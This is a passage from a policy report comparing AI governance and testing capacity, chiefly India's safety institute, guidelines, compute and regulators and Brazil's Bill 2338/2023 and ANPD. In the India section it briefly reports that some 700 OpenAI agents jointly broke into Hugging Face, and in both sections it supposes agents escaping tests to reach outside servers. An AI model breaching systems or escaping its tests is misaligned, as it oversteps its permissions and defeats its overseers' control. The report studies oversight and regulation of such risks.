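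The number of provisions is therefore a poor guide to a government's power. Australia has 45 and Britain 44, more than any other jurisdiction outside the EU. All twelve of Britain's binding provisions are in two laws, on online safety and on crime and policing, and none places a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. Kenya and Japan each have provisions in all four areas, but none are binding. The two studies' methods differ so much that Japan's law to promote AI would earn at least a B on the World Internet Conference's indicator for laws, while Schwab and colleagues found no binding provision in Japan.

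Counting only binding law can make a government look weaker than it is. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies there take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignored the central bank's guidance would risk its licence. This pressure works on firms that need something from the government, such as a licence or a contract. It probably works less well on a Californian developer whose customers sign up online.

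The study has other limits. The researchers chose the twenty jurisdictions deliberately, so the 22% is not an estimate for the world. They built their categories partly from EU law, which helps the EU look complete, and counting by section favours long documents. They used the AI model Claude to help extract 471 of the 587 records of provisions and absences, although a researcher checked each against the original. The most important limit is that they studied only texts, and a law may let a regulator demand a test that nobody there knows how to run.

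### Testers without powers

Eleven jurisdictions in the sample have a body whose job includes evaluating AI. Schwab and colleagues found that only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on its findings. The ten bodies without that power include India's institute.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests the frontier models that companies choose to submit. If it finds something alarming, it can tell the developer and publish the result, but it can't order a change. Canada has promised to expand its institute, but a Canadian expert told the researchers not to expect a general AI law because the government's priority is commercialisation. Canada has a voluntary code, but it has little effect because the major frontier developers haven't signed it.

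Governments tend to build evaluation capacity first and put off the obligations. Of the 136 evaluation provisions, 23 create institutes, toolkits, test environments or similar arrangements without requiring a test of anything. This is understandable, because a minister can open an institute without a fight in the legislature, and developers may share more with a tester that can't fine them. Neither study shows whether developers do share more, and a developer that cooperates voluntarily can stop.

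Schwab and colleagues identified 144 bodies with some role in governing AI, about four in five of which existed before they took on that role. Nearly half of the 144 can enforce rules, but only four of the 31 created specifically for AI can: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that exists only in a bill. A bank supervisor, for example, may not understand the model behind the chatbot of a bank it can discipline, and an AI institute that may understand the model can lack authority over both the bank and the developer.

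Schwab and colleagues conclude that closing this gap requires changing mandates, not building technical capacity. That seems right for Britain, which already has the testers. It is less convincing for a country with neither testers nor a mandate, because a new mandate would give it the power to act on findings but no one to produce them.

### The Kenyan and Nigerian bills

Some of the strictest rules in the sample come from countries with small AI industries. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have all drafted general AI bills with mandatory duties for the companies that provide AI. None had passed by 30 July 2026, when Schwab and colleagues stopped collecting documents. Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill would create a commissioner's office with enforcement powers. Both the Kenyan bill and Nigeria's National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill would have a regulator accredit independent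 AI auditors, much as financial regulators accredit other auditors. The Nigerian bill would also require a minister to publish a yearly report on compliance.

A Senate committee has rejected Kenya's AI bill over fears that harsh penalties and compliance rules could stifle local innovation, Ngugi (2026) reported in October in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*. The committee has recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill and that legislation wait for a national AI policy, according to Whitehead (2026) in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*. If the World Internet Conference had assessed Kenya in August, the bill alone would have put the country in tier B for laws.

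Nigeria's bill looked closer to passing. In July, the Nigerian newspaper THISDAY ran the headline *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026), but the text was still a bill at the end of that month. South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026, and Schwab and colleagues found no relevant provisions there.

Schwab and colleagues ask whether countries with smaller AI industries are more willing to regulate, and leave the question open. Kenya gives some reason to doubt that they are, since its senators objected on behalf of such an industry. Bills are also easy to draft, and the companies that would have to comply have more reason to fight them as they get closer to becoming law, so four unpassed bills are weak evidence of greater willingness.

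### What income explains

Sorting the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped by World Bank income group, and counting the EU as high-income, gives the following picture.

| | Middle-income (6) | High-income (14) |
|---|---|---|
| Has a body that evaluates AI | 1 (India) | 10 |
| That body can act on its findings | 0 | 1 (the EU) |
| Has binding provisions of its own in any of the four areas | 3 (Brazil, India and Peru) | 7 |
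| Has a binding evaluation duty that reaches developers | 0 | 2 (the EU and South Korea) |

Income seems to matter a good deal for whether a country has testers. Ten of the fourteen richer jurisdictions have an evaluation body, compared with one of the six middle-income countries. The World Internet Conference likewise found that high-income countries are stronger in safety research and evaluation, which makes sense because specialists and computing power cost money. But part of the gap it found might exist because rich governments publish more, which would raise their tiers even if they were no better at testing.

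Legal power is much less closely related to income. Half of each group has binding provisions of its own, seven of the fourteen richer countries and three of the six poorer ones. The richer group's count would rise to ten if it included France and Germany, where EU law applies directly, and the Emirates, whose only binding provisions cover a financial free zone in Dubai. Even that difference would mean little in a sample this small. Brazil has more binding provisions than Britain, although they deal with courts, elections and crime and don't apply to developers either.

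Britain, Canada, Japan and Australia are all rich and have a body that evaluates AI, but none of those bodies can make a developer change a model. These countries could presumably afford a regulator with that power, so the reason they lack one is more likely to be political than financial. South Korea, which is no richer than most of them, has passed a binding AI law.

A grant could help Indonesia hire testers, but only Indonesia's own lawmakers could give them authority. Average income is a poor guide to which skills a country lacks. The World Internet Conference found that countries with similar overall readiness differed in safety research, benchmarks and independent verification.

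## India's capacity to test and govern advanced AI

India is the only middle-income country in Schwab and colleagues' sample that has a body for evaluating AI, but it is less advanced than this suggests. It has plenty of cheap computing power and many capable engineers. However, it does not appear to have a government team dedicated to testing frontier models, and no Indian law requires foreign developers to cooperate with such a team.

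| Requirement | India in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Model access | Open-weight models are available to any tester; for closed models, India depends on the developer |
| Skilled staff | Strong in universities and start-ups, with few if any full-time government testers |
| Computing power | Ample, with about 38,000 subsidised chips |
| Sound test methods | Good research on Indian languages, but little sign of official tests for frontier risks |
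| Legal power | Considerable over banks and other Indian firms that use AI, very little over frontier developers |
| A way to act | Exists in banking and cybersecurity; unclear for a finding about a frontier model |

### What the IndiaAI Safety Institute is

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics and IT minister, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute at the end of January 2025. It is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme that began in March 2024 with a five-year budget of about ₹103 billion (roughly $1.1 billion). According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), the institute "will be set up" on a hub-and-spoke model, in which a centre inside the mission assigns projects to universities, companies and other partners. NeGD (2025), the government's e-governance division, added that the research would use Indian data and suit the country's languages and social conditions.

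IndiaAI, which runs the mission, invited applications from partners in May 2025 and closed them in July. Each successful partner would create its own "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell". The invitation lists four jobs for the institute: researching tools and benchmarks, developing Indian frameworks and guidelines, providing training, and preparing the country for the next generation of AI. It doesn't mention staff numbers, a budget or any power to demand anything from developers.

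The institute probably has little money. The government told parliament in December 2024 that the mission's "Safe and Trusted AI" pillar, which includes the institute, had about ₹205 million ($2.2 million) for five years. That was 0.2% of the mission's total. The amount may have grown since, but it would need to be much larger to pay for a laboratory like Britain's.

The pillar has funded some useful research. The mission had already chosen eight projects on responsible AI when Vaishnaw made his announcement, and in October 2025 the Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office, announced five more, chosen from over 400 proposals. The five cover bias audits, resilience testing and deepfake detection, including a detector from the Indian Institutes of Technology in Jodhpur and Madras. The projects address real problems in India, but a deepfake detector can't show whether a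 model could help someone break into a bank.

Sources disagree about whether India already has an AI Safety Institute. IndiaAI states that it "has been established", and New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, described it in March as already at work. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) also treated it as established in September. Yet on 1 October, the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) urged the country to create one. In *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, Ravindran and Joshi (2026) argued that India still needs "an operational layer of experts" who measure, monitor and inspect AI as their day job. Ravindran chaired the committee that drafted India's AI governance guidelines, so he presumably knows what the government has built.

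Whether India has an institute depends on the definition. The government announced a network, gave it a mandate and invited partners to join. A working testing body would also have permanent testers, private test tasks, agreements with developers and a record of published results. There is little public evidence that India's institute has any of these, and it does not appear to have produced an evaluation of a named frontier model.

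India may have done tests that it hasn't published. In October 2026 an Indian member of parliament told a United Nations committee that the country had developed a framework for evaluating the trustworthiness of military AI, according to Prokerala's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation*. But the framework's existence doesn't show that anyone has used it to test a frontier model.

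A network can be a reasonable design. Singapore gave the same role to a university centre, and a single office in New Delhi could hardly employ speakers of every major Indian language. But when a developer offers access three weeks before a launch, somebody has to sign the confidentiality agreement that day, keep the model secure and start testing. Scattered university cells funded by project grants will struggle to do this, and each extra cell is another place from which secrets could leak. A permanent team of perhaps twenty people at the hub would probably solve most of the problem, and the cells could supply the language tests.

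Another difficulty is that the institute sits inside the IndiaAI Mission, which also pays Indian companies to build models. The officials who fund a model would therefore oversee the people who test it, and would have a reason to prefer a good result.

### The guidelines, the white paper and the committees

The electronics ministry released the India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025. They set out seven principles and make recommendations in six areas, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The guidelines are not law, and they rely on existing statutes and each industry's regulators. The Press Information Bureau says the government is creating a governance group, an expert committee and the safety institute under this framework.

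One recommendation is that a person should approve critical actions by autonomous systems. This could stop an AI agent from shutting down part of a power grid on its own, for example. It would help most with agents that Indian companies run, because those companies can require the approval. It offers less protection against an agent that breaks out of a test in California, since that agent would be accessing Indian servers without anyone having asked it to.

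The guidelines also propose a national database of AI incidents to which companies can report without facing penalties. This is sensible, because people are more willing to report mistakes when they won't be punished for it. But reporting is voluntary, so a company can keep an embarrassing failure quiet. Ravindran and Joshi now want reporting to be mandatory. They point to the summer of 2026, when some 700 of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts much of the world's open AI research. OpenAI took about two months to get a full picture of what had happened, and needed Hugging Face's own disclosure to do so. A duty to report would not have helped much in the first weeks, because OpenAI itself didn't know what had happened.

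In January 2026 the office of the government's Principal Scientific Adviser published a white paper on what Indian officials call a "techno-legal" approach, which builds legal requirements into the technology. For example, software might prevent a bank's payment agent from sending more than a certain amount until an employee approves the payment, and record every approval for an auditor. This suits a country with many companies and few inspectors. But a faulty control may be worse than none if everybody trusts it, so somebody still has to test whether the agent can get around the limit. Vaishnaw called for a techno-legal solution again in October and said industry would have to take the main responsibility for tackling the risks, according to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026).

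Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology established AI Governance and Economic Group* records that India set up the governance group on 13 April 2026 as the AI Governance and Economic Group, a body of several ministries. According to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, the group's mandate is to coordinate policy, study the effects on jobs, draw up a ten-year plan and sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". The expert committee followed within days. Its members come from two Indian Institutes of Technology and from industry bodies such as Nasscom, the software association. Tech Observer notes that the committee only advises, and that the group and the ministries take the final decisions.

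If a university cell in Chennai found that a new open-weight model gives clear instructions in Tamil for emptying other people's bank accounts, it could tell the institute's hub, which could tell the ministry. The expert committee might then advise the governance group to warn the banks. But the group has no seat for the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, or for the regulators of securities, competition and telecoms. IAPP reports that this omission has already drawn public criticism. The Reserve Bank is the body that could order banks to respond, but there seems to be no public procedure for getting the finding to it. Officials might reach it informally, by phone for example, but that is a poor way to handle an emergency.

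### The cyber agency and the central bank

India's strongest legal powers over AI belong to bodies that existed long before ChatGPT. Since 2022, CERT-In, the national agency for responding to computer security incidents, has required companies, data centres and government bodies to report many kinds of cyber incident within six hours. These include attacks on AI systems, and failing to comply is an offence. India therefore already legally requires some AI incidents to be reported, separately from the proposed database, which would carry no penalties.

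The duty is narrow, though. If an AI agent broke into an Indian hospital's computers, the hospital would have to report it, but a developer abroad that discovered in a private test that its model could do this would not. CERT-In would also be well placed to test hacking ability, because its staff know how attacks on Indian networks work. The government told parliament in July 2026 that it was aware of AI-enabled cyber threats, according to webindia123's *Govt steps up cybersecurity measures against AI threats, committed to safe cyberspace* (2026), but this does not show that it can measure them.

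The Reserve Bank's FREE-AI committee (Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of AI) published its report in August 2025. Its 26 recommendations include AI policies approved by each bank's board, audits of AI systems and the reporting of AI incidents. The national guidelines took their seven principles from this report. The recommendations are not binding, but the Reserve Bank can turn them into binding directions without an act of parliament.

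India could therefore start serious testing most easily in banking. The Reserve Bank could require a bank to test its chatbot in Hindi and Tamil before launch and after every change of model, and to withdraw it if it fails. There is some political demand for this. *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, has warned that AI could enable cyberattacks and fraud. Many banks may depend on the same few foreign models and so share the same faults. The Reserve Bank can't solve this problem alone, because it can order each bank to stop using a model but can't order the developer to fix it.

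### What 12,800 GPU-hours would buy

The IndiaAI Mission had 38,231 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, available by March 2026 and offered them to start-ups and academics at around ₹65 per GPU per hour, according to Lokmat Times (2026). Private providers run the chips and the government subsidises the price. The mission is adding another 20,000, according to Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity*. Government bodies accounted for 78 of the 190 projects the mission had approved by March, so a public testing team could presumably use the chips too.

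Suppose that such a team rents 64 GPUs for 200 hours, or a little over eight days, to test an open-weight model.

64 × 200 = 12,800 GPU-hours

12,800 × ₹65 = ₹832,000

The bill comes to about $9,000. The ₹65 is an average across different chips, according to siliconindia's *IndiaAI Mission Powers Ahead with Subsidised GPUs, Indigenous Models & Skill Push*, and a tester would want some of the better ones. Even at three times the average price, the bill would be only about ₹2.5 million, or $27,000.

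A rough calculation shows how much testing this would allow. An open-weight model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter needs one byte. Thirteen GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each could just hold it, and sixteen would leave some memory for running it, so 64 GPUs could run four copies at once. Testing the model on 400 tasks in each of the 22 languages listed in India's constitution, with five attempts per task, would take 44,000 attempts. The four copies would have 800 hours in total, or about 65 seconds per attempt if each copy handled one attempt at a time. In practice, a copy can handle dozens at once. With thirty at once, each attempt could last about half an hour, which is plenty for a conversation and for many short agent tasks.

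People also have to write those 8,800 tasks and check them with native speakers. If each task takes two hours, which seems optimistic for a realistic fraud or hacking task, the work would take 17,600 hours, or about ten years for one person. At an assumed ₹2 million per person per year, that labour would cost about ₹20 million, or 24 times as much as the GPUs. The ratio depends on these assumptions, but the GPUs would still cost less than the labour if either cost estimate were wrong by a factor of ten.

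Some tests need more computing power, because retraining a model to bring out hidden abilities can take many runs and some agents work for days rather than half an hour. India still has plenty to spare. By July 2026 the mission had approved more than 9.3 million GPU-hours for research and development, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Govt backs 20 indigenous AI models under IndiaAI Mission*. Fifty tests of this size would use about 7% of that.

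The money goes mainly to building models. *India AI Mission* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, reports that the mission had given out over ₹11 billion in computing subsidies, more than 85% of it for developing Indian models. Part of that sum is presumably promised rather than paid, because the mission's total spending up to March 2026 was expected to reach only about ₹8.2 billion. The government budgeted ₹20 billion for the mission in the 2025–26 financial year, then cut its estimate to ₹8 billion, and set aside ₹10 billion for the following year. Since the mission spends less than half its budget, it could afford a testing team, but it has apparently not decided to hire one.

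The bottleneck for testing open-weight models in India is people, private test tasks and a clear instruction for someone to do the testing. More GPUs would change very little, and they wouldn't help with a closed model such as Claude Mythos, whose weights India can't download.

### Indian models and tests in Indian languages

The mission selected twelve start-ups and research groups from more than 500 proposals to build Indian models, according to the Press Information Bureau, and by July 2026 it intended to support twenty proposals. Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket launched models at the New Delhi summit in February. Construction World reports that some of these beat leading frontier models on regional benchmarks, especially at understanding documents. That is useful for work such as processing forms in Marathi, but these results don't make them frontier models.

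These projects help India prepare for testing, because an engineer who has trained a model from scratch knows how to retrain someone else's and where to look for faults in its data. But they also compete with testing for the same engineers. Most talented graduates in Bengaluru will probably choose a government-subsidized start-up that could make them rich over a safety cell that depends on a grant.

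*IndicSafe* showed that AI models can be tested in Indian languages at scale. But India is not a member of the International Network, so Singapore's institute prepared the Hindi tasks for the network's third joint test, although India has hundreds of millions of Hindi speakers and could surely have helped.

India's national platform for AI resources, AIKosh, had 7,541 datasets and 273 models by February 2026. These are useful to developers, but testers would still need a separate, private collection of tasks.

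Aneja (2026), in *An intelligent way to ensure AI sovereignty*, argues that India has invested less in independent evaluation than in any other part of AI policy. She notes that many smaller languages have no test datasets. She also cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, in which only 16% used rigorous methods to compare models and about half claimed to measure qualities such as "harmlessness" without defining them. An Indian institute that simply translated the popular benchmarks would reproduce these faults and introduce new ones.

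### Whether to bind developers or the firms that use their models

The government's position on legislation changed quickly in 2026. In December 2025, it told the upper house of parliament that India did not need a single AI law at that stage. By July, S. Krishnan, the senior official in the electronics ministry, wanted "a well-calibrated set of rules" but warned that designing them would take time, according to Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026). He said that even the United States, once the most vocal opponent of AI regulation, was now regulating access to certain frontier models.

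On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, and on 23 October he said that AI's risks now warranted a law. The paper had not appeared by 6 December, when Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry blamed the delay on developments in advanced models. That is understandable, but models will keep developing, so the ministry could give the same reason for delay next year. Vaishnaw has not said what the law would require, including whether it would apply to the companies that build frontier models or only to the Indian companies that use them.

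Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of AiEnsured, wants India to impose legal duties on AI developers. He told Business Standard that the country needs an "independent regulator with actual teeth", which could demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay an unsafe release. Low-risk uses would stay under voluntary standards. Padmanabhuni specialises in AI testing, so he might gain from mandatory tests, but his argument is good. Only the developer can fix most faults in the model itself, and it can ignore a request more easily than a legal duty.

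India does not yet have the testers to use most of these powers well. If a wrong decision led a developer to launch late in India or not at all, Indian start-ups would go without the model while their competitors abroad used it. The regulator also couldn't stop anyone from downloading an open-weight model. Defenders of binding rules can answer that a law could start with smaller demands, such as requiring frontier developers to hand over the safety tests they have already done and to report serious incidents. A dozen capable people could read those reports, and a developer with 100 million Indian users would probably submit them rather than leave the country.

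Chetan Mangalwedhe, founder of TalentiFi-X, would keep rules for AI models voluntary but make rules binding for uses such as hiring, credit, insurance and public services. He told Business Standard that India is "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models" and that a blanket law would burden start-ups and the Indian engineering offices of multinational companies. He would reconsider if an Indian laboratory trained a model at frontier scale, or if a system in use in India caused systemic harm. His approach fits the powers India already has. It also fits the view of analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) that wider adoption and its consequences are a more immediate concern for India than the frontier.

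It leaves a serious gap, however. Rules for Indian deployers don't cover someone in another country who uses a frontier model to attack an Indian bank, because that person hasn't deployed anything in India. Waiting for systemic harm before binding developers is fine if the first disaster is small, but nobody can guarantee that it will be. Mangalwedhe could fairly reply that an Indian law on developers wouldn't stop the attacker either. Such a law might still give the bank some warning if it required developers to tell CERT-In when a new model was much better at hacking than earlier ones.

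Aneja proposes using the government's budget as well as its laws. The Indian government is one of the country's largest buyers of AI, and it could refuse to buy any system that has not been independently evaluated for performance in Indian languages and safety in its intended setting. Foreign developers who want the contracts would have to cooperate, and the government could start without new legislation. But a procurement rule would not cover most Indians who use ChatGPT, because they signed up for it themselves.

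The case for rules at the point of use seems stronger for the next year or two, because the Reserve Bank and other regulators can enforce them now. But India need not wait for a fully staffed institute before regulating frontier developers. A short legal duty to share test results and report serious incidents would be a small burden and would give the first testers information to work from. Padmanabhuni and Mangalwedhe disagree about whom the rules should bind, but both want more independent testing, and Mangalwedhe considers it more urgent than another set of principles.

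## Brazil's capacity to test and govern advanced AI

Brazil is pursuing a general AI law with a regulator to enforce it, a step India has so far put off. The Senate passed Bill 2338/2023 in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, has not yet voted on it. If the bill passes, the regulator will struggle to do what the law requires, because Brazil has nobody to do the testing. Schwab and colleagues found no Brazilian body whose job includes evaluating AI.

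| Requirement | Brazil in December 2026 | If the Senate's bill became law |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | Open-weight models and the public versions of closed ones | More documents from developers; early access would probably stay voluntary |
| Skilled staff | Good university researchers, but no known government team for frontier models | No change unless the regulator hired testers |
| Computing power | Affordable to rent for most tests | No change |
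| Sound test methods | Some Portuguese benchmarks, mostly of knowledge | Regulators could set methods, but would first need to develop them |
| Legal power | Considerable over courts, campaigns and regulated firms; little over developers | Fines and suspensions that apply to developers |
| A way to act | Separate procedures in each sector | A coordinated system with unclear boundaries |

### What the Senate passed

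The bill sorts AI systems mainly by use. *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) describes the version that a Senate committee approved five days before the full vote. That version bans "excessive risk" uses, such as autonomous weapons and government scoring of citizens by their social behaviour. High-risk uses include running a power grid, screening job applicants and helping with medical diagnosis. The bill imposes few duties on most other systems.

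A company that puts a high-risk system on the market must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and plan how to reduce any harm. The company can choose the method. It must publish its conclusions, but it doesn't have to disclose trade secrets.

*Privacidade em Pauta* (2025), a guide to the bill by the industry federation FIEMG, explains that companies also classify their own systems. This is practical because no regulator could inspect every chatbot in Brazil. But for most systems the bill treats even this first assessment as good practice rather than a duty, so a company could skip it and assume its product is low-risk. At a hearing in the Chamber of Deputies, one speaker proposed making the assessment mandatory and simple, with a standard method within two years, which would at least give the regulator a document to check.

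Sorting by use works badly for a frontier model, because the same model might help a student with an essay and a criminal with an attack on a bank's network. Late in 2024 senators therefore added duties for general-purpose AI that poses "systemic risk", according to DataGuidance, a legal information service. Before selling such a model, a developer would have to document its tests and the remaining risks, but the model would not have to pass any particular test.

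The bill defines systemic risk by possible harm to individual and social fundamental rights. Unlike EU law, it sets no threshold for training compute, so the regulator would have to decide which models qualify. A developer might argue that a model's hacking ability does not threaten fundamental rights, and the regulator would have to be ready to respond. It could reasonably answer that an attack on a hospital threatens patients' lives.

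One deletion and one exemption weaken the bill for frontier models. Zanatta and Rielli report that senators removed a duty on every developer of generative AI to identify and reduce foreseeable risks before selling its system. The bill also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, as long as the company obeys consumer, environmental and data protection law. If an agent escaped from a developer's internal test and reached a Brazilian server, the developer could argue that it didn't have to report the escape. Losing that report would be serious because a warning is most useful before release.

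Once a system is on the market, Article 42 would require companies to report serious incidents, such as danger to life or the interruption of critical infrastructure, with details set by later regulations. Regulators could suspend a system or fine a company up to 2% of its revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million (about $9 million) per violation. That is a small fine for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model. A suspension would hurt OpenAI far more, because Brazil is one of ChatGPT's three largest markets, but a regulator would hesitate to cut off everyone who relies on the service.

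The bill divides these powers among the members of a National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA). The data protection regulator, ANPD, would coordinate the system. The other members would include the Central Bank, the regulators of telecoms, health products and electricity, a council for cooperation between regulators, and a committee of scientists. According to the newspaper Brasil de Fato, ANPD would have full powers to write rules, inspect and punish only in economic activities that have no regulator of their own.

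This design has an advantage because the Central Bank understands banks much better than a new AI agency would. But a frontier model can cause problems in several sectors at once, giving several regulators a claim to the case. Nearly a year after the Senate vote, Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota tecnica Sistema nacional de governanca e regulacao de IA* (2025) was still examining how to divide powers between ANPD and the sector regulators without overlap.

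Some senators thought ANPD would have too much power. A Senate report describes two amendments that would have deleted the clauses giving the agency full regulatory authority. If the Chamber made a similar change, Brazil might have no regulator with clear authority over the companies that build models, because no sector regulator covers them.

### The delay in the Chamber of Deputies

Brazil's Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025. Few senators had openly opposed it. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), an article from a Brazilian law firm, calls the Senate vote unanimous. Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs; texto segue para a Câmara* reports more precisely that the Senate approved the bill without a recorded vote and that three senators declared their opposition.

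A special committee of the Chamber has to approve a text before the full house votes. The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, and the deputy in charge of the text, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, agreed that Ribeiro would present it on 19 May 2026 and the house would vote on 27 May. TozziniFreire reports that neither happened, and blames political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the election calendar.

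Motta then aimed for a committee vote by 9 June and a full-house vote by the end of the month, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). On 9 June he postponed the vote again. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reports that deputies were still drafting the text and that Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first. Consulting the Senate is sensible because any changes the Chamber makes go back there for another vote. By mid-July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

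In December 2025 the government sent Congress a second bill, its own proposal for the SIA, probably because Brazil's constitution lets only the president propose laws that create federal bodies. IAB's *Indicacao no 121 2025 Mensagem 1.845 da Presidencia da Republica* (2026) reproduces the bill's opening, which puts a new Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence at the top of the system. The main bill would also make AI developers pay the owners of works they use, as *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) explains. A dispute over payment for news and songs can therefore delay the bill's rules on incidents at power stations.

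The elections did not end the delay. On 1 October the bill had 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026), and Caldero reported that it was still in the Chamber on 5 November. Grandi's *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano* (2026) reports that on 2 December Motta announced three weeks of intensive voting before the recess on 23 December, with the 2027 budget among the main priorities. That leaves little time for a bill with so many disputes. The newly elected deputies take office on 1 February. The bill should survive the change because it came from the Senate, but the special committee ends with the old Chamber. The new Chamber may therefore have to appoint another committee and another deputy to draft the text.

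The Chamber's version will probably be weaker than the Senate's, because Ribeiro writes the text on which the committee votes and reportedly favours looser duties on AI (Lourenço, 2026, *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs*). The article is openly critical of him. It also reports that he visited Google, Meta and Microsoft on a publicly funded trip, though a deputy who drafts rules for an industry has good reason to visit its companies.

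### What ANPD can do

ANPD enforces Brazil's general data protection law, which covers almost every organisation that handles personal data. In a submission to the Senate, ANPD (2024) argued that its mandate and its technical and regulatory expertise made it the best body to coordinate AI regulation. Agencies tend to favour their own expansion, but the argument has some merit because ANPD already deals with foreign technology companies across every sector, which few other Brazilian regulators do.

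In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority, ANPD, ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI and set a fine of R$50,000 for each day Meta failed to comply. It lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to inform users better and make it easier for them to object. In January 2026 ANPD, federal prosecutors and the consumer protection secretariat jointly urged the social network X to stop its Grok chatbot from creating sexualised images of real people without their consent.

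The Meta case shows that ANPD can make a large AI developer change its practices. But the evidence in both the Meta and Grok cases was easy to get, because Meta had announced its plans in a privacy policy and anyone on X could see Grok's pictures. ANPD did not have to find a model's hidden abilities or judge whether a developer's tests were sound. Those tasks are much harder, and lawyers can't do them without engineers.

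ANPD's resources are growing, but so is its workload. In September 2025 the government turned it into a regulatory agency and created 200 permanent posts for specialists in data protection. In the same month Brazil adopted a law to protect children online, and the government chose ANPD to enforce it from March 2026. The new specialists must therefore handle age checks on games and social networks as well as data leaks and complaints. A testing team of twenty would need only a tenth of the new posts. But Brazil fills such posts through public examinations, and an examination on data protection law is a poor way to find people who can elicit a model's hacking capabilities.

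ANPD's closest experience of AI testing is its regulatory sandbox, in which selected companies test products under its supervision. According to TozziniFreire, three companies take part. One makes a security system for autonomous agents, another manages railway traffic, and the third has a medical product that uses customised language models. The first cycle began in March 2026 and dealt mainly with setting up the test environments. In its first report on the cycle, ANPD found that the companies needed better communication with the University of São Paulo's AI centre. The programme was due to run until December.

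The sandbox gives ANPD useful practice, especially through the work on agent security. But the companies volunteered, and they are testing products. A frontier developer might refuse to take part or offer access for only two weeks before a launch, and ANPD has had no practice with either problem.

### Who could test a frontier model

Brazil's universities are the most likely source of testers. In the sandbox, the medical company uses the HarpIA tool for assessments with health professionals. The 2023 benchmark BLUEX uses questions from the entrance exams of two leading universities, the University of São Paulo and the State University of Campinas. Both can show how well a model works in Portuguese, but they would be little help with the fraud test described earlier because they would not show whether a model can keep up a false identity while persuading someone to transfer money.

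Brazil's national AI plan for 2024–2028 has a budget of about R$23 billion ($4.2 billion), most of it for business innovation, computing power and research. About R$103 million ($19 million), or less than 0.5%, is for regulation and governance. The plan includes a national centre for algorithmic transparency and trustworthy AI, which would be a natural place for testers to work, but testing a frontier model requires different staff from making government algorithms transparent.

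Even this small share could pay for a testing team. At an assumed R$400,000 per person per year, twenty testers would cost R$8 million a year, or R$40 million over five years, which is about 39% of the governance money. Computing power would add little, since the 12,800 GPU-hours in the Indian example would cost about $38,000 at an assumed commercial price of $3 an hour. Brazil doesn't have India's large pool of subsidised chips for start-ups, but a testing team wouldn't need one.

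### What the law already requires

Brazil's courts have some of the country's most detailed AI rules. They also have a backlog of roughly 80 million cases, which gives them a strong reason to use software that reads files and drafts decisions. In March 2025 the National Justice Council, which oversees the administration of the courts, adopted Resolution 615 on AI in the judiciary. It bans some uses, such as predicting from someone's personality whether they will commit a crime, and requires human supervision of the rest. It classifies tools that help judges weigh evidence as high-risk and those that handle routine paperwork as low-risk.

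High-risk AI tools in Brazilian courts must undergo an impact assessment, continuous monitoring and regular audits. The audit requirement applies to the courts, not to the developers of the models they use. If an audit found that a tool invents precedents, the court could stop using it, but if the fault lay in a foreign model, the court would have to ask the developer to fix it.

Other rules apply to people who misuse AI. The Superior Electoral Court bans deepfakes in campaigns and requires labels on AI-generated campaign material, and Startupi describes immediate and severe demands on companies during the 2026 elections. A 2025 law increases the sentence for psychological violence against a woman by half if the offender uses AI to alter her image or voice. A prosecutor can use these rules without testing the model. They help authorities respond after somebody has published a fake video,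 but they don't help them find out in advance whether a new model can make convincing ones.

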